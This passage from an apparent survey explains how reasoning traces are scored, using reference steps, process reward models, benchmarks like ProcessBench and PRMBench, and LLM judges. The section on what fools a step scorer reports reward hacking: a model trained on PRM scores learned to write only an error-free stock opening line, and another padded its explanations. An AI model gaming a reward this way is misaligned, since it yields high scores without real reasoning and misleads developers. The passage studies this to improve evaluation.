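Completeness also depends on the list of reference steps, and case reports are an imperfect source for that list. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that reports may omit steps, though they treat the steps that appear as essential. They couldn't calculate completeness for test recommendations because reports rarely explain why the doctors chose particular tests.

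Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark also uses case reports, report only recall so that a model does not lose marks for a good reason that the doctors left out. Their test set has 897 cases. In one, a patient with Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out a recurrence of the Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and substance use or another medical cause. Llama-3.1-8B gave only the first of these three reasons and diagnosed psychosis due to the transplant. A physician checked 89 of the automated judge's decisions about such reasons and agreed with 84.

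DeepSeek-R1's traces covered 64.2% of the reasons in this benchmark, well below their 90.79% in MedR-Bench. The two benchmarks use different cases, judges and ways of extracting the reference steps. Wu and colleagues also chose test cases that required weighing several diagnoses and had clearly explained reasoning. Recall is therefore useful for comparing models on the same benchmark, but it does not measure how much of the necessary reasoning a model can supply in general.

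Doctors also write case reports after they know the outcome. Wu and colleagues instructed o4-mini to find a cut-off point in each report so that the text shown to the models would not reveal the diagnosis, but the reference reasons still come from doctors who knew it. These doctors can explain neatly why the alternatives failed, and may leave out a suspicion that seemed serious at the time but led nowhere. A model that sensibly investigates the same suspicion gets no credit for it under recall and loses marks under strict precision. Wu and colleagues accordingly describe their score as a measure of adherence to the reasoning patterns of many clinicians, rather than to a single gold standard.

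A language model can write the reference steps more cheaply. *THINK-Bench* (2025) has 1,375 questions and 13,311 key steps, nearly ten per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these steps with access to the correct answer, so they too justify a known result. A judge model then matches the steps with the traces and calculates recall and precision as defined above. The judge is also one of the 11 models tested, which the paper acknowledges as a drawback.

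THINK-Bench also measures how much of the thinking was necessary. Its efficiency score is the share of a trace's tokens used up to the first appearance of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "10 minutes" and a model reaches it after 50 tokens, then spends another 150 checking, its efficiency is 25%. A model that guesses the answer in its first line and then works out why will score close to zero, even though all the reasoning that supports the answer comes after the guess. Efficiency in MedR-Bench instead counts useful steps wherever they occur. To allow for useful checking, THINK-Bench reports the quality of a model's reflection separately.

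### Valid solutions by another route

Even a perfectly accurate reference describes only one way to solve the problem. Consider a fifth trace for the tank, trace E:

60 / 4 = 15. 20 / 4 = 5. 15 − 5 = 10.

In trace E, the full tank would take 15 minutes to empty and the last 20 litres would take 5 of those minutes, so 20 litres are left after 10 minutes. This argument is as good as trace A's, but it never mentions the 40 litres that have to drain. If the evaluator requires whole steps to match, E gets zero for both recall and precision, like trace B. Under VCR-Bench's rule, all three of E's steps would count as incorrect.

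Matching only the result of each step does not solve the problem. Trace E then gets credit for its final 10, but so does B:

| Trace | Reasoning | Whole steps must match: recall, precision | Only results must match: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | Two errors that cancel | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| E | Sound | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/3 |

The faulty trace now scores higher than a valid one, because E has a step that the reference lacks. The problem is probably less severe for VCR-Bench's own questions, where many key steps record events in a video that any good answer has to mention.

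One remedy is to record several reference solutions, as marking schemes for proofs often do, and keep the trace's best score against any of them. The lists have to stay separate. If the evaluator pooled the steps of A and E, there would be five, and neither trace would contain them all. With E as a second reference, both traces score 1. But a model could also solve 60 − 4*t* = 20, or subtract 4 litres at a time until 20 are left, and each route needs its own list. Even one list per question takes experts a lot of work. Zhou and colleagues employed ten medical experts to write one reference for each of the 500 questions in MedThink-Bench, and they attribute the benchmark's small size to the labour involved. Strong models are also the most likely to find a solution that none of the references include.

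The other reply is to match more flexibly. In MedThink-Bench, the judge receives the model's whole explanation and one expert step at a time, and decides whether the explanation adequately supports that step, regardless of order or wording. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) goes further and gives full marks for "clinically defensible equivalents" of the required reasoning. Unlike simple recall, it also distinguishes between kinds of omission. A response that misses several critical components, such as a dangerous diagnosis or a reason not to give a drug, gets the lowest mark, while one that misses only supporting steps gets a middle mark.

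This approach suits problems where every good argument must address certain points. For example, a doctor should rule out a dangerous alternative that fits the same symptoms, no matter how they reach the diagnosis. The tank problem has no required step like this, since A and E have only the answer in common.

Zhou and colleagues found that a judge given the expert steps agreed closely with medical experts, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.87 across the 12 models. Without those steps, the same judge's correlations were only 0.01 to 0.27, and it gave every model an average of at least 0.82, whereas the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. The reference evidently helps a great deal. But the experts' own score was the share of necessary steps that the explanation contained, so a judge that counted steps from an expert list had an advantage. The result shows that such a judge can find listed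 steps, but it is much weaker evidence about how the judge would score a valid solution that isn't on the list.

Flexible matching can also give too much credit. In one MedThink-Bench case, the judge credited a line of reasoning that Qwen3-32B had tried and later rejected. The risk is greater with thinking models because their traces contain many abandoned ideas. Some of DeepSeek-R1's higher completeness in MedR-Bench may come from such matches.

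THINK-Bench's instructions let the judge accept reasonable steps that the reference lacks, although its published formula for precision counts only steps that match the reference. The more freely a judge may accept such steps, the more it has to work out for itself whether a step is correct. That is easy with trace E, but the judge may not be able to do it on the questions that led *MME-CoT* to supply a reference.

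## Step scores learned from human labels and from final answers

A process reward model (PRM) can score a trace without a reference solution. Developers train it on many labelled steps so that it can predict the labels of new ones. Some labels come from people who read the steps. Others come from a program that checks how often a model reaches the right answer when continuing from a step, so a PRM can still depend on the answer key used to make its training labels.

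### From step scores to a trace score

A typical PRM receives the question, the earlier steps and the step to score, and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, most PRMs are language models with a small extra layer at the end that outputs this number. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that classifies a step as correct or incorrect, and trained the model to classify each step at the line break after it.

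For a step with label *y* and a predicted probability *p* of being correct, the usual training loss is

loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

The loss is smallest when *p* equals the label *y*, whether *y* is 0, 1 or a value in between, such as 0.375. The meaning of the score therefore depends entirely on what the labels represent.

Some newer PRMs generate an analysis before giving a verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one version that outputs only a verdict for each step and another that outputs its reasoning first. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also gives the scorer the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones, because a step that looks like a mistake may make sense given what follows. But this scorer can't score a step in an unfinished trace until a model has completed the trace.

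To rank whole traces, an evaluator has to combine the step scores. The table applies four common rules to three made-up sets of scores.

| Step scores | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The third row could be trace C, with a low score for "60 − 20 = 50" and high scores for the correction and the division. The slip lowers the trace's overall score under every rule except the last-step rule.

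*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) treats each score as the probability that its step has no error, and multiplies the scores. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps are correct, the product is the chance that the whole trace is correct. But each extra step lowers the product, so ten better steps score lower than four worse ones in the table. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for scorers that classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for scorers that output values on other scales. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last score from Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and the minimum from Qwen's, which looks for the first error.

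The rule for combining step scores can change which trace is chosen even when it barely changes accuracy. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, used step scores from a Qwen PRM to pick the best of 32 traces for each of 500 competition problems. The product and the geometric mean picked different traces for 216 problems, yet led to almost the same number of right answers, 372 and 369. Zheng also deleted a necessary step from one of the traces. Across seven scorers and two benchmarks, the deletion changed the chosen trace more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points, although the difference was small for the Qwen scorer.

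### Labels from people

The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI produced for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It has about 800,000 labels for steps in model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. When Zheng, Zhang and colleagues trained their PRM on these labels, they counted neutral steps as correct.

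A careful annotator would mark "60 − 20 = 50" as wrong in trace B, even though the trace ends with the right answer. Such labels measure validity and in principle need no answer key, but annotators often have one. For *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators read the standard solution beside the model's and looked for the first "significant" error, meaning a step that is incorrect or that makes the right answer unreachable unless the model revises it. The second criterion means the labels also measure utility. Annotators then labelled every step from that error onwards as incorrect, which would fail all three steps of trace C, including the correction.

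The main objection to human labels is their cost. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes them as high-quality but slow and expensive to collect, and hard to scale, especially in mathematics, where annotators need expertise.

### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to label steps without annotators. The label is the estimate of utility described earlier, the share of a model's continuations from a step that reach the right answer. If *N* continuations produce the answers *a*₁ to *a*_N, and *a*\* is the reference answer, the label is

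(number of answers *a*ᵢ equal to *a*\*) / *N*.

Suppose a model continues trace B eight times from "60 − 20 = 50". Five continuations carry the 50 forward and report 12.5. In the other three, the model notices the mistake, or makes a second one that cancels it, and reaches the correct answer, 10. The false step gets a label of 3/8, the share of continuations that succeed. If a developer turns these shares into yes-or-no labels and counts any success as a yes, the false step is labeled correct.

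A true step can score lower than a false one. Trace E opens with "60 / 4 = 15", the start of a valid but less obvious solution. If the model completes that solution in only two of eight attempts, the step's label is 0.25. These labels are reasonable estimates of utility, since the model is more likely to reach 10 from the false step, but they should not be read as estimates of validity.

Labels made this way also depend on the model that writes the continuations. A model that always rechecks its subtraction might recover all eight times and raise the false step's label to 1. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues raise this objection, and add that a correct final answer is poor evidence of correct steps on hard problems, where models often reach the right answer through faulty steps. The label also varies by chance, with a standard error of about 0.17 for eight continuations and a true success rate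 of 0.375.

The trained PRM is answer-blind, so it can score a tank trace without being told that the answer is 10. But every label it learned from required a reference answer. If the answer key had wrongly said 12, continuations that reached 10 from "60 − 20 = 40" would have counted as failures, and the PRM would have learned to give a correct subtraction a low score. The method also can't label a proof or an open-ended argument that has no final answer to check. Because the labels depend on checking final answers, a high score from such a PRM is not independent evidence that answer scoring is reliable.

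### Conditional V-information

Another measure of utility looks at how much easier a piece of text makes it to predict the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier give the formula for conditional V-information (CVI) as

CVI(*t* → *a* | *q*) = −log *g*′(*a* | *q*) + log *g*(*a* | *q*, *t*).

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the correct answer, and *t* is the text being evaluated, such as a step. The model *g*′ learns to predict the answer from the question alone, and *g*′(*a* | *q*) is the probability it gives to *a*. The model *g* learns to predict the answer from the question and the text together, and *g*(*a* | *q*, *t*) is the probability it gives to *a*. The V stands for the family of models that may make the prediction, which matters because text is informative only to a model that can use it.

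Suppose *g*′ gives the answer 10 a probability of 0.2. Given the step "60 − 20 = 40", *g* gives it 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, the step's CVI is log₂(0.8 / 0.2), or 2 bits. If "60 − 20 = 50" lowers the probability to 0.1, its CVI is −1 bit, which correctly penalises the false step. But trace B continues with "50 / 4 = 10". If this step raises the probability to 0.95, the two false steps together score about 2.2 bits, more than the true subtraction, because the second one states the answer.

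CVI needs no continuations or human labels, but both terms of its formula include the correct answer. If the model's own answer were used instead, the score would measure how strongly the text points to that answer, whether right or wrong. One group of researchers has used CVI to help judge validity, but combined it with a separate model that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

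### Finding the earliest error

ProcessBench tests PRMs on 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve open-weight models. The problems range from school exercises to olympiad questions. The PRM must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues chose the earliest error because later steps are hard to classify. For example, in the ordinary wrong solution to the tank problem, "50 / 4 = 12.5" is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

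Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise labelled the solutions. They initially hesitated over hard problems, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions and answers. Three annotators judged each solution, with up to two more if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three annotators agreed, as well as the few solutions that had a wrong answer but no error the annotators could find. They would probably have discarded a case like trace D.

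Among solutions with right answers, 51.8% contained an error on Omni-MATH. The share was lower on the easier parts of the benchmark, at 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 32.2% on OlympiadBench. These figures count all errors, including those the answer did not depend on.

The benchmark's score combines a scorer's accuracy on solutions with an error, *E*, and its accuracy on solutions without one, *C*:

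F1 = 2*EC* / (*E* + *C*).

A scorer that accepts everything has a *C* of 100% but an *E* of 0%, so its F1 is 0. If a PRM outputs a number instead of a verdict, the evaluator needs a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of the benchmark, so even an answer-blind PRM needed some labelled test cases.

| Evaluator | How it works | Average F1 |
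|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B (2023) | PRM with labels from continuations | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (2024) | PRM with human labels | 56.5 |
| GenPRM-7B (2025) | PRM that writes an analysis | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B (November 2026) | PRM that also reads later steps | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | General model with a prompt | 61.9 |
| o1-mini (2024) | Thinking model with a prompt | 87.9 |

The gap between the first two rows is consistent with the criticism of labels from continuations, but the two PRMs also started from different base models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) offers a closer comparison because it trained its models in a shared set-up. In that set-up, a PRM trained on machine-made "pseudo-labels" got a very low F1, and the paper concludes that human step labels remain particularly important for this test.

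Labels based on final answers can still be useful if training makes better use of them. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write long critiques of solutions. The model earned a reward for correctly judging whether the final answer was right, and a further reward if its critique helped another model correct a wrong solution. It was trained without step labels but did better on ProcessBench than critics trained with them, though its rewards still needed reference answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a PRM without step labels or reference answers, and its F1 was 8 to 14 points higher than an LLM judge's across the different parts of ProcessBench.

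Zhang and colleagues describe GPRM as 5.4 points ahead of strong baselines, but their table shows it only 1.5 points ahead of GenPRM. Both score well below o1-mini, a general thinking model from 2024 that received only a prompt.

Much of the remaining difficulty in ProcessBench is in locating the error. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested several evaluators in *OPV*, using a slightly different F1 formula. When the evaluators only had to decide whether a solution contained an error, gpt-oss-120b scored 94.2 and Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 87.8. When they had to name the exact step, the scores fell to 80.3 and 73.2. *OPV* attributes the high detection scores to the age of the solutions, which came from models without extended thinking and contain fairly elementary errors.

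They built a harder test, OPV-Bench, from 2,200 solutions by stronger models, which another model had condensed to their key steps. Without reference answers, gpt-oss-120b scored 64.1 for the exact step and the Qwen PRM scored 66.0. Their verifier, OPV-32B, scored 74.7, but it had the advantage of training on labels from the same annotation project.

### Nine classes of error, and longer traces

A single F1 score doesn't show which faults a PRM misses. PRMBench, which Song and colleagues released in 2025, sorts its test cases into nine classes, most of which *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) defines briefly. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical counterpart, gives the scoring formula that both benchmarks use:

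PRMScore = ½ F1 for wrong steps + ½ F1 for correct steps.

Each F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over individual steps. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' figures to compare an early PRM with one from November 2026.

| Class | What it tests | Math-Shepherd-7B | GPRM-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Unnecessary steps | 44.0 | 69.5 |
| Non-circular logic | Circular reasoning | 50.3 | 64.8 |
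| Empirical soundness | Claims contrary to fact | 49.4 | 80.3 |
| Step consistency | Steps that contradict each other | 44.5 | 76.1 |
| Domain consistency | Claims that do not fit the domain | 41.3 | 75.4 |
| Confidence invariance | Errors stated too confidently | 47.7 | 82.6 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | Missing conditions | 47.2 | 65.9 |
| Deception resistance | Misleading steps | 48.6 | 75.2 |
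| Multi-solution consistency | Correct solutions by different routes | 86.1 | 99.5 |
| Overall | | 47.0 | 74.6 |

GPRM is much better than Math-Shepherd in every class. It is weakest on circular reasoning, missing conditions and redundancy, which a scorer can't detect by checking a calculation in isolation. A redundant step may be true, so the overall score mixes several criteria for a good step. Meta-evaluation can test whether a scorer trained for one criterion works for another. The last class is easy because a scorer can do well on it by accepting everything. Several general models scored 100 on it, including one with an overall score of 57.5.

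PRMs have done much worse on the long traces of thinking models. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs of each trace into about 16 sections, each covering one subtask. Annotators then marked whether each section was correct and useful.

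The evaluator has to find every wrong section, not just the first. He et al. did not trust cut-offs from other benchmarks, so they counted a section as wrong if its PRM score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had an F1 of 29.2, and the 72-billion-parameter version had 26.4. GPT-4-turbo, prompted as a judge, had the highest F1, at 40.8.

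The fixed cut-off probably makes the PRMs look worse than they are. The section that Qwen's smaller PRM scored lowest in a trace was wrong 49% of the time, so the PRM's ranking of sections carried some information that the cut-off lost. The PRMs' performance also varied less with trace length than the judges' did. These early-2025 results predate most of the PRMs that read more context, and DeltaBench's traces come from an early generation of thinking models.

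### What fools a step scorer

Many PRMs too often rate wrong steps as correct. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM recognised 95.4% of correct steps on PRMBench but only 30.7% of wrong ones. They trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution incorrect. A PRM trained mostly on correct steps can reduce its training loss by favouring the label "correct".

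Generosity does more harm than strictness when a PRM picks the best of many traces. Let *p* be the share of traces that are sound and α the chance that the scorer passes an unsound one. If the scorer passes every sound trace and chooses at random among those it passes, then as the number of traces grows, the chance that its choice is sound approaches

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × α).

This has the same form as the earlier formula for right answers, with false passes in place of lucky answers. If 10% of traces are sound and the scorer passes half of the others, the chance of choosing a sound one levels off at 18%, however many traces the model writes. If the scorer instead rejects half of the sound traces but passes no unsound ones, writing more traces makes up for the rejections.

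Agrawal and colleagues reduced the false-pass rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1% by training on pairs of steps, so that a correct step had to score above a wrong one in the same position. They made additional "wrong" steps by moving later steps of the solution to earlier positions. But a step that comes too early may still be true, so this training could penalise a model that validly skips ahead.

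A medical PRM tested in *MedPRMBench* erred in the opposite direction. It caught 83.8% of wrong steps but flagged so many correct steps as wrong that its PRMScore was only 56.1.

Tiwari and colleagues looked for the cues that PRMs rely on by editing ProcessBench solutions. Rewording a solution barely changed its score, and changing the numbers in the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by 0.85 on average, both of which are desirable. But removing the question lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07, even though nobody can check a solution's groundedness without the question. Adding a false assumption to a solution lowered the Skywork PRM's score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for Qwen's.

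These weaknesses matter more when a model is trained against the scorer. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, using only PRM scores as the reward. With Skywork's PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. On new problems, rewording the model's solutions removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means that much of what the model had learned was style. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no errors for the PRM to mark down.

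The small model could hardly solve AIME problems at the start, so it was unlikely to raise its reward by reasoning better. A stronger model might exploit the scorer less. However, *VeriGate* (2026) reports the same pattern. When a PRM supplied the whole reward, the PRM score rose quickly while the score for final answers stayed nearly flat.

Rewarding only the outcome leaves the reasons unchecked, as Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They used rules for allowing or blocking computer requests, for which a program can calculate exactly which features determine each decision. This let them score the reasons in an explanation exactly, without a learned PRM. A reward that checked only the decision ranked the worse of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

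They also tried rewarding explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. Its reward reached 0.94, but its exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When they trained the model on the exact score instead, that score rose to an average of 0.871 on rules it had not seen.

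## Language models as judges of reasoning

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a trace and written instructions for assessing it. Unlike a PRM, it needs no training on labelled steps, so researchers can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt. It can also be cheap to run. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score 13,500 traces for about $12.

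### What a judge returns

Researchers use LLM judges in three main formats. The judge may score the whole trace against a rubric, give a verdict on each claim in it, or look for the first error, as prompted models do on ProcessBench. The formats treat traces B and C from the tank problem differently.

| Format | Trace B: 60 − 20 = 50. 50 / 4 = 10. | Trace C: 60 − 20 = 50. Wait, 40. 40 / 4 = 10. |
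|---|---|---|
| Score for the whole trace | Low | Middling or high, depending on the rubric |
| Verdict on each claim | Wrong, wrong | Wrong, right, right |
| First error | Step 1 | Step 1 |

A search for the first error gives the same result for both traces, although only B's answer depends on the error. A score for the whole trace can distinguish them but doesn't show which step lowered the score. Judging each claim separately gives the most detail, but a long trace may require a hundred verdicts.

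Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026), in *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, built a pipeline of this last kind that uses the same large Qwen3 model twice. First, an "Atomizer" splits the trace into steps, copying the text word for word so that it does not correct errors. Then a "Judge" assesses the steps one at a time on versions of Lee and Hockenmaier's four criteria. They call groundedness "factuality" and include agreement with known facts in it. A step has utility if it makes progress towards the solution and does not loop.

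Langner and colleagues used the pipeline to assess training data. They started with traces translated into Polish and had a language model rewrite each one in three styles: a short summary, a much longer version, and childlike language with vague filler in place of some details. The pipeline then scored 1,000 examples of each version.

| Version | Factuality | Validity | Coherence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
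| Original | 95.0 | 94.3 | 97.5 | 84.5 |
| Summarised | 92.2 | 87.3 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| Lengthened | 94.8 | 95.2 | 98.5 | 87.0 |
| Childlike | 78.0 | 65.8 | 91.4 | 54.4 |

All four versions were meant to follow the same line of thought to the same answer, so the differences in score come mainly from how the reasoning is written. The summaries lost seven points on validity because the judge treated omitted steps as gaps in the logic. When commercial models are evaluated through summaries, the judge may therefore mark a model down for steps that the summariser left out. The childlike version probably deserved some of its low validity score because it had lost many of its calculations, but it still scored above 90 on coherence. Langner and colleagues checked a separate judge of final answers against a human expert, but they report no such check for the step judge.

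### The Filtered Reasoning Score

Pathak and colleagues use whole-trace scores to compare models. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the model's full response, the reference answer and a rubric. It is therefore not answer-blind, and the next section covers how that can change a judgement. It gives a whole number from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on each of four dimensions:

- Faithfulness: the reasoning has no contradictions, unjustified leaps or hidden shortcuts.
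- Utility: every step is necessary and the calculations are correct.
- Coherence: each step leads smoothly to the next.
- Factuality: the statements are accurate and grounded in the problem.

Faithfulness here means internal consistency, not whether the trace reflects what led the model to its answer.

If *s*_d is the score on dimension *d*, the reasoning score of a trace is

¼ Σ (*s*_d − 1) / 4,

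which runs from 0 to 1. In one example, a reader takes three days to finish a 249-page book, and the question asks for the number of pages per day. Phi-4-Reasoning, a thinking model from Microsoft, correctly divides 249 by 3 to get 83. It then repeats phrases such as "I'll produce final answer" for about 8,600 characters. The judge gave it 2 for faithfulness, 1 for utility, 1 for coherence and 5 for factuality, so its reasoning score is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4, or 0.31.

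The four dimensions may amount to only two separate measurements. Across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, faithfulness, utility and coherence correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, while factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four dimensions. Some overlap is likely because the rubric deducts marks for "logical leaps" under faithfulness and for "missing connecting logic" under coherence, which are hard to tell apart. If faithfulness, utility and coherence all measure the same thing, it makes up three quarters of the score.

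The rubric also penalizes self-correction. A small DeepSeek model was asked to find the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132 and add 11. It first found a factor of 4, noticed that another method gave 12, checked the result several times and correctly answered 23. The judge gave the reasoning 2 on every dimension, for a score of 0.25, partly for contradicting itself and partly for redundant checking.

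The "filtered" part of the name refers to the choice of traces. Pathak and colleagues point out that deployed systems often generate several outputs and use the one in which the model is most confident. They therefore score only confident traces:

1. The model writes 16 traces for each problem.
2. The confidence of a trace is the average probability of its least likely 10% of tokens.
3. The researchers pool the model's traces for a benchmark and keep the 10% with the highest confidence.
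4. The judge scores a random sample of 50 of these. Their average, multiplied by 100, is the Filtered Reasoning Score (FRS).

The test covered nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, some of them thinking models, on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and common sense. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, single attempt | Accuracy, most confident traces | Reasoning score, random traces | FRS |
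|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.2 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.9 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.4 | 49.8 | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9 | 79.3 | 77.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.5 | 64.5 | 73.2 | 68.1 |

Pathak and colleagues conclude that models with the same accuracy can differ sharply in the quality of their reasoning. In their clearest example, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B tied at 63.6% accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but had FRS values of 94.0 and 77.5. This gap comes from the filter, because when the judge scored randomly chosen traces on the same benchmark, the Qwen model was ahead by 79.5 to 74.8. The result therefore shows that the DeepSeek model's confidence is a better guide to its good traces than the Qwen model's is, but it doesn't show that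 the DeepSeek model reasons better in general.

Some of the differences in FRS may also come from accuracy. The smaller DeepSeek model ranked eighth of nine on single attempts but second on FRS. However, its most confident traces were right 70.2% of the time, compared with 42.9% for its single attempts. A judge that knows the answer is likely to give higher marks to traces that reach it.

Phi-4-Reasoning is the best evidence that FRS measures something that accuracy doesn't. Its most confident traces were right 79.3% of the time, more often than those of any other model, yet its FRS was only 69.7. Many of these traces give a short, correct solution and then fall into a loop, as in the example of the 249-page book. The loop also helps a trace pass the confidence filter. For a 200-token solution, confidence depends on the 20 least likely tokens. If the model adds 1,800 tokens of highly predictable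 repetition, the least likely 10% grows to 200 tokens, roughly the whole original solution, and the average probability of those tokens rises.

Pathak and colleagues accept that repetition inflates their confidence measure, but argue that the judge corrects for this by giving repetitive traces low scores. The low scores do identify bad output, but the argument that 249 / 3 = 83 is sound despite the repetition after it. In another of their examples, the model picks the right option for a physics question without deriving it, then repeats itself. FRS penalises both traces, though only the second lacks an argument.

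### TRACE and the structure of arguments

In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) approach quality differently, by looking at the role each sentence plays in an argument. They use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, in which data support a claim, a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier expresses how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal raises an exception or counterargument. Kim and Yang add two roles based on the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people oversee their own thinking: monitoring, such as noticing a possible error, and evaluation, or judging whether the reasoning is right.

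TRACE does not prompt a large model. A small classifier, trained on about 100,000 sentences that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had labelled, gives each sentence one or more of the eight roles, or none. Fixed rules then turn the labels into a score, without a reference answer:

TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence.

State validity measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of allowed combinations, averaged over all sentences. A sentence's score is the number of labels it shares with an allowed combination, divided by the number of distinct labels across both. A claim on its own is allowed and scores 1. A claim with a qualifier scores 0.5, because one of its two labels matches "claim". Monitoring on its own scores 0.

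Transition coherence looks at each pair of neighbouring sentences that have labels. Moving from data to a claim is good, as is moving from monitoring to a claim. Moving from monitoring to more monitoring, or to a qualifier, is bad. Other moves are mostly neutral. The formula is

transition coherence = ½ × ((good − bad) / total + 1).

Suppose the classifier labels the subtraction in the tank problem as data and the division as a claim. Traces A and B then both score 1, because the rules don't check whether 60 − 20 is 50. If "Wait, 40" counts as monitoring, trace C has a state validity of 2/3 and a transition coherence of 3/4. Its TRACE score is then 0.69, so the trace that corrected its mistake scores lower than the one whose mistakes cancelled out.

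Kim and Yang acknowledge that fluent reasoning from a false premise can score highly, and that hesitant reasoning that reaches the right answer can score poorly. They tried many sets of good and bad transitions and kept the ones whose scores correlated best with benchmark accuracy. Answer keys therefore helped define what counts as a good argument in TRACE, although they are not used in scoring.

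When TRACE, which scores structure, was the only reward in training, the model's traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. Adding a reward for length led to well-structured but irrelevant reasoning. TRACE helped only when the reward also included correct answers. Accuracy on GSM8K then reached 84.7%, compared with 77.9% for a model rewarded only for accuracy and length.

### What misleads a judge

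A common worry is that LLM judges overlook bad logic when the final answer is right. CALM, a 2025 benchmark of judge biases, calls this "fallacy oversight". It tests for this with pairs of responses that have the same correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better response in each pair, turning its reasoning into nonsense but keeping its answer. A good judge should then prefer the other response.

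In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran CALM's tests on seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models. The decision models, most of which are adapted language models, return a probability for each option instead of text. They did well on the test with the nonsensical response. The typical model's probability for that response fell by 0.83, and five of the eight, including Jev and D1, changed their verdicts in 92–99% of cases.

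These fallacies are easy to spot, though. In one, the price of a pen depends on unicorn horns and a dragon's scale. A judge that rejects this may still miss a plausible gap in a proof. The medical study by Zhou and colleagues raises more concern about judging ordinary reasoning, because their judge was much more generous than the experts when it worked without the experts' list of steps.

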